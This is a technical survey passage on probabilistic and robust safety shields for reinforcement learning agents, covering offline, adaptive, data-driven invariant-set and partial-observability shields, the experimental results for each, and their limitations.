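Some designers have only a record of past operation and cannot collect samples at will. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on such a record without letting the agent act. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from the same record. They assume that the designer knows the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions exist, but not the transition probabilities.

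The shield uses Hoeffding intervals. It permits an action if, even in the worst case, the agent can still avoid unsafe states and reach a target with at least the required probability. With high confidence, every permitted action also meets this threshold in the real environment. As with other per-action thresholds, the total risk of a run can exceed the risk allowed for each action. The guarantee also requires every state to have an action that meets the threshold. In states without one, the software permits the least risky actions.

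Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with algorithms for safe policy improvement, which are designed to produce a policy at least as good as the one that generated the data. One such algorithm copies the old policy wherever there is little data. This is safe only if the old policy was safe, so they shielded the old policy as well.

Each experiment was run 1,000 times on four simulated tasks, the largest being a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states. The shield helped most with small datasets, and its advantage shrank as the data grew. In Pacman, the average of the worst ten runs with the shield was better than the average of all runs without it.

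Galesloot and colleagues judged safety from the rewards. In their tasks, only unsafe states give negative rewards, so a policy with a negative average reward must sometimes enter an unsafe state. On randomly generated environments, the shielded policies' average reward began slightly below zero. A positive average does not show that a policy is safe, because rewards for reaching the goal can outweigh the penalties for occasional accidents.

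### Shields that adapt during training

Both of these methods need data before they can produce a shield, and somebody has to collect it safely. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent collect the data while it learns. The method assumes that the possible transitions are known, that their probabilities stay constant, and that the agent can only start from the initial state. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates the intervals and computes a new shield, which looks 100 steps ahead and allows a risk of 5%.

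A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement. Before the agent has tried an action, the interval is so wide that the action looks dangerous, so the shield blocks it and the interval never shrinks. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. In an episode of 100 steps, the agent takes about five unshielded actions, so the shield's guarantee does not cover training.

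Another option is an optimistic shield, which assumes the best probabilities in each interval instead of the worst. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, an optimistic shield permits the action and a robust one blocks it.

The experiments covered five simulated environments with 202 to 2,000 states, with each run repeated 100 times. In one environment, the agent had to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it could slip at every step. The final policy was unsafe in 40% of episodes without a shield and in none with the adaptive shield. In another, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well that could pull it in. The adaptive shield reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 99% to 4%, about the same as a shield computed from the true probabilities. However, it also reduced the reward from 30 to 8, while the agent earned 20 with the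 shield based on the true probabilities.

A longer horizon made the agent near the gravity well safer but less successful. When the horizon increased from 6 to 200 steps, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 47% to 1.5%, and the reward fell from 25 to 1.2. On the two roads, the agent could take the dangerous road with any horizon up to 75 steps, because the risk over so few steps stayed within the limit.

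Robust shields were not always the safer choice. In an aircraft task where the agent had to avoid another plane that changed altitude at random, the final policy under the standard robust shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found a mediocre route early, and repeated visits narrowed the intervals along it. That route then looked safer than alternatives the agent had hardly tried, so the shield kept the agent on it. Optimistic shields left the agent freer to find a better route.

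Most of these results come from a type of interval that adapts faster than Hoeffding's but carries no guarantee for a finite amount of data. Brorholt and colleagues also tested intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. (The paper prints the formula for their width without the square root. This is probably a misprint, since the printed formula would make the intervals about 18 times too narrow at 1,000 attempts.)

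### Invariant sets from data

Interval models learn about each state separately, which is impossible if the states are continuous. Hashimoto and colleagues share data between states by assuming a linear Markov decision process, in which the probability of reaching any given region is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. The system's dynamics can still be nonlinear. The algorithm has to learn only the weights.

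The algorithm estimates the probability of staying safe and subtracts a margin that is larger where data are scarce. It works backwards over N steps and keeps the states from which the agent can remain in the set with the required probability. The proof assumes that the designer fixed the set in advance. In practice the algorithm searches for the set, and the one it finds may look good on that dataset partly by chance. The proposed solution is to find the set with one dataset and certify it with a fresh one. Each later update needs another fresh dataset or a more demanding statistical argument. The method also needs an initial safe set.

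The only test was a simulated mountain car with two state variables and 108 features. With a deep Q-learning agent, training runs without any violation rose from 9 of 30 to all 30, and runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28. With a simpler agent, all 30 runs were again safe, but runs that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20.

The theorem does not cover this test. The simulated car moves deterministically, so its probability of landing in a given region jumps from 0 to 1 as the starting state changes. The theorem requires features that change gradually, and a weighted sum of such features cannot jump. The safety margin also came from a tuning parameter instead of being derived from the required confidence. The test is evidence that the procedure can work in practice, though 30 safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

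### When the shield cannot be sure of the state

All these methods assume that the shield observes the current state correctly. When the state is uncertain, a shield can instead use a list of possible states, as with the drone that may be in B1 or B2. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combined such a shield with deep reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. The designer supplies a graph of every possible transition, without probabilities. After each step, a program updates the list using the graph and the new observation.

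Carr and colleagues report that the shield kept agents safe in tasks with rare rewards, and that it could speed up learning and improve the final policy. They also found that agents remained safe after training with a shield, so the designer could eventually switch off an overly cautious one. This does not hold in general, because the quadrotor trained with PS2-RL went above its ceiling in every episode once the researchers removed the shield's layer.

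Shields that list the possible states without their probabilities work poorly when a detector makes rare mistakes. If a detector reports "clear" in front of an obstacle once in 10,000 images, an obstacle remains possible after every "clear" report, so the shield has to brake every time. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) argue in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that such shields can be too conservative to use. The local shields of Carr and colleagues keep the lists short enough to compute with but do not solve this problem.

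*Conformal prediction* leaves unlikely states off the list. It measures a network's errors on examples with known answers, then makes each list just long enough to include the true state with a chosen probability. If the errors in distance are below half a metre in 95% of the examples, a reading of 30 metres becomes a range from 29.5 to 30.5. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a shield that permits an action only if it is allowed in every state on the list. The case study is an experimental system that uses camera images to guide aircraft along taxiways.

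The 95% applies to a single prediction. If errors are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that the true state will be missing from the list at least once in 100 decisions. Not every miss leads to an accident, but the designer cannot work out the risk of a whole run from the 95%. The examples must also resemble the situations the agent meets later, and Scarbro and Mangal point out that a change of policy is enough to break this condition. Suppose most of the example images show the aircraft near the centre line, where the network is accurate. A policy that drifts towards the edge of the taxiway will then produce more errors than the examples suggest.

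### Intervals for the detector's mistakes

Scarbro and Mangal avoid this dependence on the policy by estimating the detector's error rates separately for each true state. They assume the dynamics are known exactly and use labelled data to compute Clopper-Pearson intervals for the error rates. At runtime, the shield keeps a range for the probability of each state instead of a plain list of states.

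Their worked example has two states, which could stand for a clear road and a blocked one. The shield starts with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6 that the road is clear. The detector now reports "clear", which it does with probability 0.7 to 0.9 on a clear road and 0.2 to 0.4 on a blocked one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the road is clear is at least

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

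and the opposite choices give an upper limit of 0.87. If the designer requires a probability of 0.6 before the car may drive on, the shield blocks it. The midpoints of the ranges would give 0.73, so a shield that used them would let the car drive on.

After several observations, the exact set of possible probabilities becomes too complicated to track, so the shield encloses it in upper and lower bounds found by solving linear programs. The bounds may include impossible combinations, which makes the shield stricter but keeps the proof valid. On the four benchmarks, this method was feasible for the smaller models but not the largest. A variant that samples possible combinations can handle larger models, but Scarbro and Mangal give no proof that it is safe.

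The new shield is built from an ordinary shield that would be correct if it knew the true state. With a chosen level of confidence, based on the labelled data, each action the new shield permits has at least the required probability of being one the ordinary shield would permit. The intervals account for the limited number of images, but if all the images come from clear days, they do not account for fog, which changes the error rates.

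### What a verified rule needs from the detector

A symbolic rule depends on the same step. A theorem prover can show that the car stays safe if it always satisfies v² ≤ 16d, where d is the real distance to the obstacle, but the software has only an estimate of d. With a camera, that estimate usually comes from a neural network. Hunt and colleagues' allowance ε covers the difference only if it is large enough. If the detector can overstate the distance by up to 6 metres, the car needs the rule v² ≤ 16(d − 6). At 20 m/s and a reading of 30 metres, the car correctly fails this rule (400 > 384), because the obstacle may be only 24 metres away.

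Replacing or guarding a neural policy with a symbolic rule therefore still leaves an unverified network in the system if another network estimates the state. It can make the problem more manageable, because engineers can compare an estimated distance with a measured one, whereas they cannot measure whether an action was right. But tests cover only the situations tried, and a formal proof would need a definition of which images show an obstacle, which nobody has. The image problems in VNN-COMP do not need this definition because each concerns only small changes to one picture.

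### Few tests on physical systems

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, Galesloot and colleagues, Brorholt and colleagues, and Hashimoto and colleagues tested their shields only in simulation, using data from the same simulated environments in which they evaluated the agents. The learned models could be wrong because of limited data or unsuitable features, but not because the environment had changed since the data was collected, for example through worn brakes or a new kind of hazard. The tests therefore show how the shields cope with small samples, but not how they cope with such changes.

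There is much less evidence from real machines. It consists of one run with a model racing car by Kochdumper and colleagues, and work on penalties with a real quadrotor by Bejarano and colleagues. The results for full-size cars are simulated, as are those for the hot-water tank, the closest example to an energy application. A single run with a model car cannot show how often a shield would intervene over months of use, or what would fail first as the machine aged.
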